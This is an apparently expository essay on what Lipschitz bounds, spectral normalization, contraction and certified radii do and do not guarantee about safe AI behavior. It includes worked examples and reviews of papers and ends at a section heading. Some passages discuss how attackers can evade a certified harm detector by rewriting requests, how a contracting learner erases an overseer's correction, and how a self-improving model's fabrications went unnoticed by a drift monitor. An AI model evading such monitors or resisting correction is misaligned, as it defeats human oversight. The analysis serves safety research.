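# What Stability Guarantees on Learning Systems Do and Do Not Imply for Safe Behavior

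## What do contraction, Lipschitz bounds and spectral normalization promise?

A stability guarantee is a mathematical limit on how far one quantity in a system can move when another changes. A Lipschitz bound limits how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Spectral normalization rescales a neural network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that such a bound holds. A process that runs over time is contracting if any two runs with the same inputs approach each other at an exponential rate.

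These tools matter for AI safety because developers can apply them to the parts of a system that most affect its behavior. Many AI systems contain a value representation, which scores states, actions or answers as better or worse. Examples are the value function of a game-playing program, which estimates future reward, and the reward model used to train a chatbot, which scores the chatbot's answers. Many systems also contain a safety representation, which is internal activity that the model, or a classifier reading that activity, uses to tell harmful requests or outputs from harmless ones. If a tiny disturbance can reverse either part's verdict, limiting how much the disturbance can change that part may make the system safer, depending on exactly what the limit covers.

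### Distance and the Lipschitz inequality

An image, a network's internal state and a full set of weights are all vectors, or lists of numbers. The usual distance between two vectors is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, so (1, 2) and (4, 6) are 5 apart. Another distance takes the largest difference in any single coordinate, which makes the same two points 4 apart. A change can be small in one distance and large in another, and no standard distance measures meaning. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in bounds, that anyone claiming robustness must first define what counts as a small change.

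A function f satisfies the Lipschitz inequality with bound L if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant of f, and any larger number is a Lipschitz bound. For a smooth function of one variable the constant is the steepest slope. The function 3x + 7 has constant 3, and x² has none over the whole number line, since its slope grows without limit. The German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz wrote down an early form of the condition in 1864, in a study of Fourier series. He later used it, as Brau and colleagues recount, to settle when a differential equation has exactly one solution.

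The Lipschitz inequality compares outputs only with each other, not with correct answers. Adding 1,000 to every output or reversing every sign leaves the Lipschitz constant L unchanged. A harm detector that labels every request harmless has a Lipschitz constant of zero, the best possible value.

### From one layer to a whole network

A basic neural network alternates two operations. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, and then an activation function bends the result. In the difference between two outputs of Wx + b the vector b cancels, which leaves W(x − y). The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore the most that W can stretch any vector. Mathematicians call this number the spectral norm of W, and it equals the matrix's largest singular value. (Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along a particular set of perpendicular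 directions. For a diagonal matrix they are simply the absolute values of the diagonal entries.)

Activation functions also have Lipschitz constants. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1. The S-shaped sigmoid function has constant 1/4, and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, has constant 1/2. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, proves the sigmoid and softmax values and notes that earlier papers gave 1 for both, which is a valid upper bound but not the smallest one. Some components, including the standard attention layers of language models, have no finite constant.

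To cover a stack of layers, researchers use the product rule. If f has bound A and g has bound B, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ B ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ B·A ‖x − y‖,

so the combined function has bound B·A. Repeating the step gives a bound for a network of any depth: multiply the spectral norms of all the weight matrices, together with the constants of the activations.

The product rule is always valid but usually loose. Take two linear layers on two-dimensional vectors, W1 = diag(3, 0.5) and W2 = diag(0.5, 2). Their spectral norms are 3 and 2, so the rule gives a bound of 6. But together the layers act as W2W1 = diag(1.5, 1), which stretches vectors by at most 1.5. The bound is four times too large because multiplying the norms treats both layers as stretching the same direction most, while here W2 halves the coordinate that W1 triples.

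The error compounds with depth. With ten copies of this pair in a row, the bound is 6¹⁰, about 60 million, while the true stretch is 1.5¹⁰, about 58. Skip connections, which add a block's input back to its output, inflate the bound further. Luo shows that adding one to a block with bound A raises the bound to 1 + A, so fifty such blocks with A = 1 have a bound of 2⁵⁰, roughly a million billion. Computing the true constant is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every network as networks grow.

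A proven Lipschitz bound can be too large to rule out any behavior of practical concern. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) constrained the weights of a small language model, with 145 million parameters, throughout training. The model matched the 39.4% accuracy of an unconstrained baseline on internet text, but its proven Lipschitz bound was 10²⁶⁴. On one batch of 393,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), its largest internal activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Activation size and Lipschitz constants measure different things, but the model was clearly operating far from the worst case that the bound allows.

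### Spectral normalization

*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced the technique to stabilize training rather than for safety. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Training often failed because the discriminator behaved erratically. Miyato and colleagues divided each of the discriminator's weight matrices by its spectral norm, which gives every layer norm 1. With activations such as ReLU, the product rule then gives the whole network a Lipschitz bound of 1. Training became steadier, and the generated images were as good as those of earlier methods or better. Others choose a different bound, as in *Neural Lander* (2018), a study of drone landing that rescales the layers of a learned model so that the whole network meets the chosen value.

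Computing a spectral norm exactly at every training step would cost too much, so Miyato and colleagues estimate it by power iteration:

1. Start with a random vector u.
2. Multiply u by the transpose of W and rescale the result to length 1. Call it v.
3. Multiply v by W and rescale to length 1. This is the new u.
4. Take uᵀWv as the estimate of the spectral norm.

Each pass through steps 2 and 3 turns the vectors further toward the direction that W stretches most. For W1 = diag(3, 0.5), starting from a u with equal coordinates, the estimate of the spectral norm is 2.960 after one pass and 2.99997 after two. Weights change little between training steps, so Miyato and colleagues reuse the last u and run only one pass per step.

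The estimate approaches the true value from below, so dividing by it can leave a norm slightly above 1. Dividing W1 by 2.960, for example, leaves a matrix with norm 1.013. In the discriminator that Miyato and colleagues monitored, the layers' norms mostly stayed within 0.05 of 1, though two layers deviated by more than 0.1 early in training. Deviations of that size hardly affect image quality, but they invalidate a certificate that assumes a norm of exactly 1.

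*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative that approaches the spectral norm from above. It repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose and takes a root of the size of the result. For W1, its first two values are 3.041 and 3.0006, both valid upper bounds. The paper also raises a problem with convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across an image. The original method flattens the filter into a matrix and normalizes it, but this matrix is only a rough proxy for the layer's operation.

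Even with an exact norm, normalization rescales every singular value, not just the largest. Dividing W1 by 3 gives diag(1, 0.167), which shrinks the second direction to a sixth instead of a half, although it was already within the bound. Newhouse and colleagues developed a more selective method that approximately caps the singular values above a threshold and leaves the small ones nearly unchanged. An ideal cap at 1 would turn W1 into diag(1, 0.5).

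Normalizing the other matrix as well gives diag(0.25, 1), and the two layers together become diag(0.25, 0.167). The proven bound is 1, but the true constant is 0.25. The network is only a quarter as sensitive as the bound allows, purely because the product rule is loose.

### Contraction, and how it differs from Lyapunov stability

Lipschitz bounds concern a single pass from input to output. In many systems, however, each state determines the next, as when a robot's position now determines its position a moment later, or a learning algorithm updates its last estimate. If a map F takes each state to the next and has a Lipschitz constant ρ below 1, the process is contracting. Two runs that start a distance d apart are at most ρd apart after one step and ρᵏd after k steps.

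The rule "halve the state and add 3" is a contraction. Started from 0 and from 16, it produces 3 and 11, then 4.5 and 8.5, then 5.25 and 7.25, and the gap halves each time. Both runs approach 6, the fixed point, which the rule leaves unchanged. Banach's 1922 theorem guarantees that a contracting process with an unchanging rule has exactly one fixed point and converges to it from any start. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (Davydov and Bullo, 2024) describes the effect as exponentially fast forgetting of initial conditions, and its examples include value iteration, a standard method for computing value functions.

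The definition is similar for continuous-time processes. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) calls a system strongly contracting at rate c if the distance between any two trajectories shrinks at least as fast as e⁻ᶜᵗ. This distance may weight some coordinates more than others, and choosing the weights well is often the hard part of a proof.

Spectral normalization usually limits the spectral norm of a weight matrix to 1, which is not enough to guarantee contraction. For example, a rotation has spectral norm 1, but it preserves the distance between any two points however many times it is applied.

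Contraction is easy to confuse with the older notion of stability due to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Lyapunov's method starts from a known equilibrium, a state in which the system can rest. The analyst looks for a function, comparable to energy, that falls along every trajectory until the system arrives there. Contraction compares trajectories with one another and needs no known destination. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, give an example for each side of the difference. Their first system is

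dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁² − x₂.

The squared distance from the origin falls steadily, so every trajectory converges to it. Two neighboring trajectories can still move apart on the way. Near the point (0, 3), a small gap in x₁ grows at first, at rate 2.

The second example, dx/dt = −x + eᵗ, is contracting, and the gap between any two solutions shrinks like e⁻ᵗ. But the growing input eᵗ makes every solution grow like eᵗ/2. Solutions that start at 0 and 10 have both passed 74 by time 5, when they are only 0.07 apart. Contraction by itself limits how far apart runs can be, but it limits the size of the state only if something else, such as a rule that doesn't change over time or bounded inputs, keeps the path they converge to bounded.

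Contraction limits the effect of disturbances. Tsukamoto and colleagues prove that if each step of a contracting process has an error of at most e, the disturbed run eventually stays within about e/(1 − ρ) of the undisturbed one in ordinary distance. For errors of up to 0.1, this bound is about 0.2 when ρ = 0.5 and about 10 when ρ = 0.99.

### Four different guarantees

Papers use "stable" and "robust" for several different guarantees. It helps to ask of each one what changes and what the proof limits.

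| What changes | What the proof limits | Usual name | A question it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Output | Input–output Lipschitz bound | How far can a harm score move when someone alters a prompt slightly? |
| Earlier state | Later state | Contraction | Does a wrong starting estimate fade? |
| Weights | Output | Weight–output Lipschitz bound | How far can answers move after a small update to the weights? |
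| Training data | Learned weights | Algorithmic stability | How far do the weights move if one training example changes? |

The input–output bound is the best developed of the four. For classifiers, it can give a certified radius, which is a distance within which changes to the input provably do not alter the decision.

Proving one stability guarantee does not prove another. For example, if w is fixed between −1 and 1, the output of the function wx never changes by more than x does. But changing w by 0.1 changes the output at x = 1,000 by 100, so a bound on the effect of input changes does not give a bound on the effect of weight changes that holds for every input. Sensitivity to inputs and sensitivity to weights are still related. Newhouse and colleagues observe that in a layered network, the effect of changing an early layer's weights depends on how strongly the later layers respond to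 their inputs.

The rule "multiply the state by 1.1" has a one-step Lipschitz constant of only 1.1, but over 50 steps the gap between any two different states grows about 117-fold. A contracting rule can also be very sensitive to its input. Under the rule "halve the state and add 1,000 times the input", a lasting change of 1 in the input eventually shifts the state by 2,000.

A learned function with a small Lipschitz constant can still change greatly when its training data change slightly. For example, suppose a learner sets w to +1 if most of its examples carry a positive label and to −1 otherwise. Every function it can learn has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but if the labels are almost evenly split, changing one label can reverse the sign of the learned function. Luo reviews theorems in which a smaller Lipschitz constant gives a tighter limit on the gap between a model's average error on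 its training examples and on new ones. Those theorems limit the gap in error, not how far the weights move, and they assume that the new examples come from the same source as the training examples.

### Safe behavior and the inference under test

None of the four guarantees is stated in terms of harm. Safe behavior depends on how likely a system is to cause harm in use and how large that harm is when it occurs. Expected harm combines the two by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding the results. This average can hide a rare catastrophe, so the probability of very large harm needs separate attention. Both quantities depend on who uses the system, what they ask of it, which tools it can operate and what other safeguards are in place. The same chatbot can be fairly safe as a homework tutor but dangerous with access to a laboratory's ordering system, even though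 its weights and Lipschitz constants are identical in both settings.

Inferring that harm is bounded because an internal quantity is bounded requires further premises, since the bound concerns distances between vectors and harm concerns events in the world. Some methods, such as barrier functions, start from a set of states that people have designated as safe, so they need less additional argument to support a conclusion about harm.

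Researchers hope that stability guarantees can support safe behavior because many known failures occur when small disturbances grow inside a network, and a proof covers every disturbance up to a given size, including those that no tester thought to try. Tsukamoto and colleagues present contraction as a source of safety guarantees for controllers that use neural networks, and Newhouse and colleagues list AI safety protocols among the possible uses of input–output bounds.

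## If a learner's values are guaranteed to converge, what do they converge to?

A contracting learner's final values don't depend on where it started, only on its update rule and the data or feedback it receives. Contraction guarantees that the learner settles, and at what speed, but doesn't determine which values it settles on.

### The contraction theorem and its error ball

If each step of a process shrinks ordinary distances by a factor a below 1, errors of at most d per step eventually leave it within about d/(1 − a) of its undisturbed run. The general theorem extends this limit to weighted distances. Tsukamoto and colleagues describe the weighting with a matrix M, called the contraction metric. Its eigenvalues, the weights it puts on squared length, must all lie between two positive numbers m₁ and m₂. If each step shrinks every small gap, measured with M, by the factor a, then after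 k steps the ordinary distance between the clean run and the disturbed run is at most

aᵏ·D/√m₁ + √(m₂/m₁) · d(1 − aᵏ)/(1 − a),

where D is the starting gap measured with M. The part that contains D fades, and what remains approaches √(m₂/m₁) · d/(1 − a), the radius of the error ball. If the weights range from 1 to 100, the radius is ten times what it would be with equal weights. In continuous time, with contraction rate α, the fraction becomes d/α.

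Every symbol in this bound describes a gap, a speed or a disturbance, and none of them depends on whether the limit is good. For any contraction F in ordinary distance and any point p, the map G(x) = F(x) + p − F(p) contracts exactly as fast as F and has the same error ball, because the constants cancel in G(x) − G(y). But G(p) = p, so p is the fixed point of G, and a process with the same guarantee can therefore converge to any point.

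Control engineers rarely worry about what a system converges to, because they choose the target themselves. *A Theoretical Overview of Neural Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and colleagues, 2021) proves that a machine controlled by a neural network that imitates a contracting controller converges to a ball around a target trajectory, and that the ball grows with the network's error. The theorem takes the trajectory as given, so it bounds a drone's distance from the trajectory even if the trajectory runs through a wall. The target for a value representation usually comes from data, a reward function or people's ratings, and developers often cannot tell in advance what it is.

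### Fast convergence to a wrong value

Let x be a learner's valuation of some action, and let v be the value that its feedback assigns to the action. At each step the learner keeps 80% of its old valuation and takes the rest from the feedback:

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.2v.

The learner's fixed point is v, the value its feedback carries, and the distance to v is multiplied by 0.8 at each step whatever v is. If the designers wanted +1 but the feedback carries −1, perhaps because someone coded a rating scale backwards, the learner converges to −1 at the same rate.

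| Step | v = +1, start at 0 | v = −1, start at 0 | v = −1, moved by hand from −1 to +1 at step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −0.34 |
| 10 | 0.89 | −0.89 | −0.79 |
| 20 | 0.99 | −0.99 | −0.98 |

The learner converges to a wrong v exactly as fast as to the right one, and the error ball is then centered on the wrong value. If v is −1 and random disturbances shift x by up to 0.05 at each step, the ball's radius is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, so the valuation eventually stays between −1.25 and −0.75. The theorem therefore proves that noise of this size will never bring the learner near the right value, +1.

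The last column of the table shows what happens when someone notices the mistake and corrects the valuation once, by adding 2. The valuation turns negative again at the fourth step, and after ten steps only about 0.21 of the original 2 remains (2 × 0.8¹⁰). A faster contraction erases the correction sooner. If the learner kept only half of its old valuation at each step, about 0.002 would remain after ten steps. A contracting value system therefore undoes any one-off correction that leaves its target unchanged. To hold the valuation at +1, an overseer would have to add 0.4 at every step, which has the same effect as changing v from −1 to +1.

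Wu, Yu and Yin (2026), in *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, make the same distinction for systems that repeatedly revise their own output. They separate changes to the current state from structural changes, which alter the rule that produces the next state. Replacing the verifier that checks a model's drafts is a structural change, as is adding information that stays in the model's context for all later rounds. Editing one draft changes only the current state, and even a large jump in that state is not evidence of a lasting change. To test for a structural change, they propose starting the system from chosen states before and after the intervention and checking whether its next steps differ.

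Contraction is useful when the target is right. With v = +1, if an attacker pushes the valuation down by 2, that displacement also shrinks to 0.21 after ten steps. But contraction can't remove the attacker's change while keeping the overseer's edit, because both are displacements of the state. The argument also applies only while the learner keeps updating from the old feedback. If developers correct a model's weights and then stop training, no further updates will erase the correction.

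### Value iteration with the wrong reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program through rewards for its actions. The value of a state is the total reward the program can expect from that state onward, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Value iteration computes these values by repeating one update. For each action available in a state, it adds the immediate reward to γ times the average old value of the states that may follow, then takes the largest of these sums as the state's new value.

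This update is a contraction with factor γ if distance is measured as the largest difference between two sets of values at any single state. If two sets of old values differ by at most D everywhere, their averages over following states also differ by at most D, and multiplying by γ reduces this to at most γD. Taking the best of several actions cannot increase this bound. For a fixed policy (a fixed rule for choosing actions), *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the error after k updates is at most γᵏ times the initial error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces every convergence rate of this form to the same contraction inequality, applied k times.

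The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as the estimate converging to the true value function, where "true" means correct for the reward function the designer supplied. Designers often supply a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as clicks in place of satisfaction.

For example, a program might repeat one action forever, with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of −1 each time. If γ is 0.9, value iteration replaces the old value V with 1 + 0.9V. Starting from 0, the value becomes 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, reaches 6.5 after ten updates and 9.95 after fifty, and converges to 10. Under the true reward, repeating the action is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. If the program could also do nothing for a reward of zero, it would still choose the harmful action every time, because that action has the higher learned value.

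Contraction does help to bound this kind of mistake once someone supplies a limit on the reward error. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026), a study of compact descriptions of reward functions, derives the bound. Let E be the largest difference between the true and the proxy reward, and D the largest difference between the best achievable values under each. One update gives D ≤ E + γD, so

D ≤ E/(1 − γ).

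In the example, E is 2, which allows a value error of up to 2/0.1 = 20, the gap between 10 and −10. If E were 0.01, the value error could be at most 0.1, or 1 if γ were 0.99. A proof of this kind can therefore support a claim about true values, but the limit on E has to come from evidence about the reward in every state the program may reach.

The harm from a reward error also depends on which states it affects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines proxies that reward an instrumental goal, a state that matters only as a step toward something else. In its main example, reaching the final goal brings a large reward M but then keeps the program in an ordinary state for a very long time. If a program that stays at the instrumental goal receives an average proxy reward of M/20 per step, the best policy under the proxy is to stay there and never pursue the final goal.

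Other errors are harmless. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy-gradient training, which makes high-reward outputs more probable. An output whose proxy reward is below the model's initial average generally does not become more probable, so the size of the error in that reward usually matters little unless the output's true reward is the highest of all.

Developers usually cannot measure the error in a learned value, because they do not know the true value. They often track the Bellman error instead, which is the amount by which one more update would change the estimate. In the example above, the value 10 has a Bellman error of zero under the proxy, although it is 20 away from the true value. Even when the reward is correct, the Bellman error is a poor guide to the error in the value. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) compares two value estimates with equally large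 Bellman errors at γ = 0.99, one of which is wrong by 100 and the other by 1.

### When predictions change what they predict

In the examples so far, the learner's target was fixed, but many deployed models change their own future data. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) analyzes what happens when developers respond by retraining, or repeatedly fitting a new model to the data that the last one produced.

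A model is performatively stable, or a fixed point, if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. No other model has a lower loss (a numerical penalty for errors) on that data. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data it would itself produce.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under certain assumptions about the loss and about how the data responds to the model. The loss must curve upward around its minimum with strength at least c, and its slope must change by at most β per unit of change in the data. The data must also satisfy a Lipschitz bound, meaning that its distribution shifts by at most ε per unit of change in the model's parameters. The shift is measured by the earth mover's distance (the least average distance probability has to travel to turn one distribution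 into the other). Each round of retraining then multiplies the gap between any two models by at most εβ/c, so convergence is guaranteed if εβ/c is below 1.

The main example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Let X be a known feature, equal to +1 or −1. The forecaster announces ½ + θX as the chance of heads, and the actual chance is ½ + bX + εθX, where b is the part of the bias that the forecast does not influence. For squared error, the stable forecast has θ = b/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = b/(1 − 2ε).

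With b = ε = 0.2, retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ and converges to 0.25. The optimal θ is 1/3. At the stable point, the forecaster announces 75% for X = +1, the coin lands heads 75% of the time, and the average loss is 0.1875. At the optimum, the forecaster announces 83% and the coin lands heads only 77% of the time, but the average loss is lower, at 0.1833, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A bank using the same strategy could make some borrowers default more reliably. A performative optimum minimizes the stated loss, which may not be good for the people affected.

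In the coin example, the stable and optimal points are close, and Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which they always are. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, the two points are at most 2Lε/c apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) uses a counterexample to show that this closeness can mean little. A model with parameter θ produces data z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (c/2)θ².

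When β = c = 1, ε = 0.75, and θ ranges from −1 to 1, each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ converges to 0 from any starting value. A deployed model's loss on its own data is (0.5 − 0.75)θ² = −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0, so retraining converges to the worst available model. The distance bound is 1.5, but every model is within 1 of the stable one, so the bound rules out no models.

Each step toward convergence looks like progress. A developer who deploys θ = 1 has a loss of −0.25, the lowest possible. On the data from that deployment, θ = 0.75 would have a loss of −0.28, so the developer switches. The switch changes the data, and the loss rises to −0.14. As *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains, data from a stable model's own deployment cannot refute the claim that the model is optimal. The developer can discover that a different model would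 do better only by trying it or by knowing how the world would respond.

Stability is still useful in practice. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a stable model is easier to certify than an optimal one, that developers can find it by retraining alone, and that the two coincide under certain conditions. Without the limit on ε, however, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case where the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever.

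Miller and colleagues also propose a way to look for the optimum directly. The developer first estimates how the data respond to different models, then minimizes the loss with that response included. They show that this problem has no misleading local minima when ε is below c/(2β) and the responses meet a further condition. The method works because it uses information about the world that the contraction proof does not contain.

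### Good generalization from wrong labels

Most models learn from a fixed set of examples, and their developers want to know whether the models will perform as well on new examples. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff proposed a now-standard test for this in 2002. A learning algorithm is uniformly stable with bound s if swapping one training example for another changes the resulting model's expected loss on any example by at most s.

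*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) gives a short proof that stability limits the gap between training and test loss. Suppose we train model A on a set that contains an example z, and model B on the same set with z swapped for a fresh example from the same source. Stability guarantees that the expected losses of A and B on z differ by at most s. Because z is a new example for B, the expected losses on training examples and on unseen ones also differ by at most s.

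They then calculate s for stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights slightly after each randomly chosen example. Consider two training runs on sets of n examples that differ in a single one. The runs pick the odd example with probability 1/n at each step. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth and the steps are small enough, the shared examples never push the two runs apart. The odd example pushes them apart by at most twice the step size times L, where L is the Lipschitz bound of the loss with respect to the weights. Adding up the expected pushes gives

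s ≤ (2L²/n) × (sum of all step sizes).

With L = 1, 10,000 examples and 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the expected gap between training and test loss is at most 0.02.

Kozachkov, Wensing and Slotine (2022), in *Generalization in Supervised Learning Through Riemannian Contraction*, use contraction to reach the same kind of limit. They treat the swapped example as a disturbance to training. If no single example can push the weights harder than ξ, the swap changes the average push by at most 2ξ/n, and the error ball limits how far apart the two sets of final weights can be. The resulting bound shrinks as 1/n and does not grow with training time. It also covers some losses that are not bowl-shaped, provided that training provably contracts. A later paper in this line of work, *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026), covers a common variant in which each step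 carries over part of the last one.

These results matter for safety because a small s rules out, on average, a harm detector that has merely memorized its training examples and is useless on new requests. But the theorems compare training and test loss on examples from the same source, scored by the same loss. Suppose that 5% of requests involve a type of fraud that the annotators did not recognize and marked as harmless. A detector that learns the labels perfectly has no error on the training set or on a test set labeled by the same annotators, so the gap is zero even though the detector misses every case of that fraud.

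A small gap does not imply a small loss either. An algorithm that returns the same model for any data is perfectly stable, with s = 0, however bad that model is.

### Drift limits in self-improvement

What a learner's values converge to matters most when the system revises itself many times without close supervision. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes safeguards for this kind of recursive self-improvement and supports them partly with a contraction argument. It tests the safeguards on Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. In each cycle, the model answered a task, an evaluation scored the answer, and a new prompt asked the model to improve on it. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout.

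Sahoo and colleagues measure drift with an index that compares each answer with the model's first one. Differences in meaning make up 38% of the index, shifts in the statistical distribution of answers 29%, format 21% and vocabulary 12%. They used a small calibration run to set an alarm threshold of 0.44. They separately check for violations of explicit constraints, such as invalid code or fabricated facts. The main experiment covered 189 tasks, with up to 20 cycles each.

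| Task type (63 tasks each) | Quality, first to last | Mean drift | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 to 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 to 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 to 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Mean drift was below the threshold for all three types of task, yet the truthfulness tasks produced 170 violations, including 91 fabrications and 48 cases of overconfidence. An answer can evidently stay close to the original by this measure and still contain invented facts. The index can even penalize an improvement, because correcting a common misconception in the first answer adds drift, while repeating it adds none. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the starting behavior is misaligned, their index measures distance from misaligned behavior.

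The theoretical part of the paper models expected drift Δ with the recurrence

Δ(next) ≈ LΔ + Lμ,

where μ is the average gain in quality per cycle and L is a Lipschitz constant that relates changes in quality to changes in drift. If L is below 1, drift converges to Lμ/(1 − L). Sahoo and colleagues assume this recurrence rather than derive it. Their other assumption, that drift changes by at most L times the change in quality in each cycle, does not imply it, because nothing in that assumption makes old drift fade. With L = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, the recurrence gives a limit of 0.1. The per-cycle assumption alone allows drift to grow by 0.05 every cycle and reach 1, the top of the scale, after 20 cycles.

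The reported numbers do not fit the recurrence well either. Quality rose by 0.088 on average, and the mean time to convergence was 8.8 cycles, so μ is about 0.01. For the limit to equal the overall mean drift of 0.335, L would have to be about 0.97. Drift starting from zero would then move only about 14% of the way to its limit in five cycles, but the measured drift leveled off within three to five. This check is rough because the gains were larger in early cycles, but it does not support the formula.

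The paper also reports inconsistent convergence rates. One passage gives 27.5% next to a count of 173 out of 189 tasks, which is 91.5%. The summary table gives 91.0%, and a figure caption says 72.5% did not converge. The experiment had no comparison run without the safeguards, so it cannot show how much they reduced drift.

Wu and colleagues treat a similar assumption more cautiously. They fitted an exponential curve to the size of the changes a language model made as it repeatedly revised an abstract. The fit implies a contraction factor of about 0.4 per round. If that factor applied to every disturbance, an edit to the draft would keep about 1% of its effect after five rounds. But they point out that shrinking steps in a single run do not establish contraction. A more direct test would be to have the model revise different drafts and measure whether they become more alike.

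Drift is still worth monitoring because the evidence from thorough testing becomes less relevant as a model's behavior changes. Sahoo and colleagues measure drift from the first answer rather than the previous one, so small changes that add up to a large one still trigger the alarm. In the 16 tasks they count as unstable, the system crossed a warning threshold after 4.5 cycles on average, early enough for a person to step in. They also recommend saving a checkpoint at every cycle so that developers can return to an earlier version. They describe the whole framework as necessary but insufficient, and in their experiment only the explicit check for fabrications caught them.

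## What does a Lipschitz certificate say about a decision?

A model whose weights no longer change can still reverse a decision when its input changes slightly. A classifier scores each possible label and picks the one with the highest score. If the scores have a known Lipschitz bound, a short calculation converts the margin (the gap between the top two scores) into a certified radius. No change to the input within that radius can alter the decision.

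### From a margin to a radius

Suppose someone moves the input by a distance r. By the Lipschitz inequality, the list of scores then moves by at most Lr. The movement that hurts the margin most lowers the top score and raises the second by the same amount a. Together these two changes move the scores by √(a² + a²) = a√2, so a is at most Lr/√2, and the margin shrinks by at most 2a = √2·Lr. The decision cannot change while this is less than the margin, so

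certified radius = margin/(L√2).

Labels with lower scores start further behind, so the same radius covers them too.

With scores of 2.0 and 0.6 and L = 1, the margin is 1.4 and the radius is 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. At that distance, the worst possible change brings both scores to 1.3. Once developers know L, they can compute the radius for an input with a single run of the model.

A large margin does not by itself show that a decision is stable. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both the margin and L by 10, so the certified radius stays the same. In an example from Brau and colleagues, ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier, had a margin of 10.2 on one image, but a change of length 0.07 to the image removed it. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 with a margin of only 0.34.

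The proven bound also has to be small for the certificate to be useful. Newhouse and colleagues computed a bound of 10²⁶⁴ for their language model, so a margin of 10 would give a radius of about 7 × 10⁻²⁶⁴. A model without a useful certificate may still be hard to fool in practice.

Developers who want useful certificates therefore keep L small and train the model to produce wide margins. Brau and colleagues describe one such method, GloRo, which adds an extra label meaning "no certificate". The extra label's score is the second-highest score plus L√2 times the radius the developer requires. In the example above, a required radius of 0.5 gives the extra label 0.6 + 0.71 = 1.31, which is below the top score of 2.0, so the original decision stands. A required radius of 1 gives it 2.01, which makes it the highest-scoring label, and the system can then decline to answer or pass the case to a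 person.

Certified robust accuracy, the usual summary figure, is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. The share that is actually robust may be higher, because the proof can fail for inputs that are robust. Accuracy under attack can overstate that share, because attack algorithms may fail to find a damaging change that exists. Chiron and colleagues use the two figures together to bracket the true value.

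### Stable and wrong

Suppose a detector of harmful requests receives a harmful one, scores it 2.0 for "harmless" and 0.6 for "harmful", and mistakenly lets it through. The margin is again 1.4, so with L = 1 a valid proof guarantees that the detector also lets through every variant of the request within a distance of 0.99.

Brau and colleagues write that certification shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a model makes a wrong prediction with high confidence, the certificate guarantees the same wrong prediction throughout the ball around that input. Certifying correctness would require the model to have access to the true answer while in use, and they write that no current method comes close to this.

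Certified robust accuracy takes correctness into account only because the test examples have labels. Chiron and colleagues, for instance, set the radius to zero whenever the model's answer is wrong. An operator who sees a new request has no label, and so can't tell from the certificate whether a "harmless" verdict is correct.

How much a certificate helps also depends on whether an attacker has to stay near a particular input. Someone who tampers with a stop sign wants drivers to keep seeing a stop sign, so the change must be small. But an attacker who wants dangerous instructions can rewrite the request from scratch, and a certified radius around the original request doesn't limit the new one. If the attacker only disguises a request that the detector correctly blocks, for example with misspellings, the detector provably blocks the disguised version too, as long as the change is smaller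 than the radius.

### What counts as a small change

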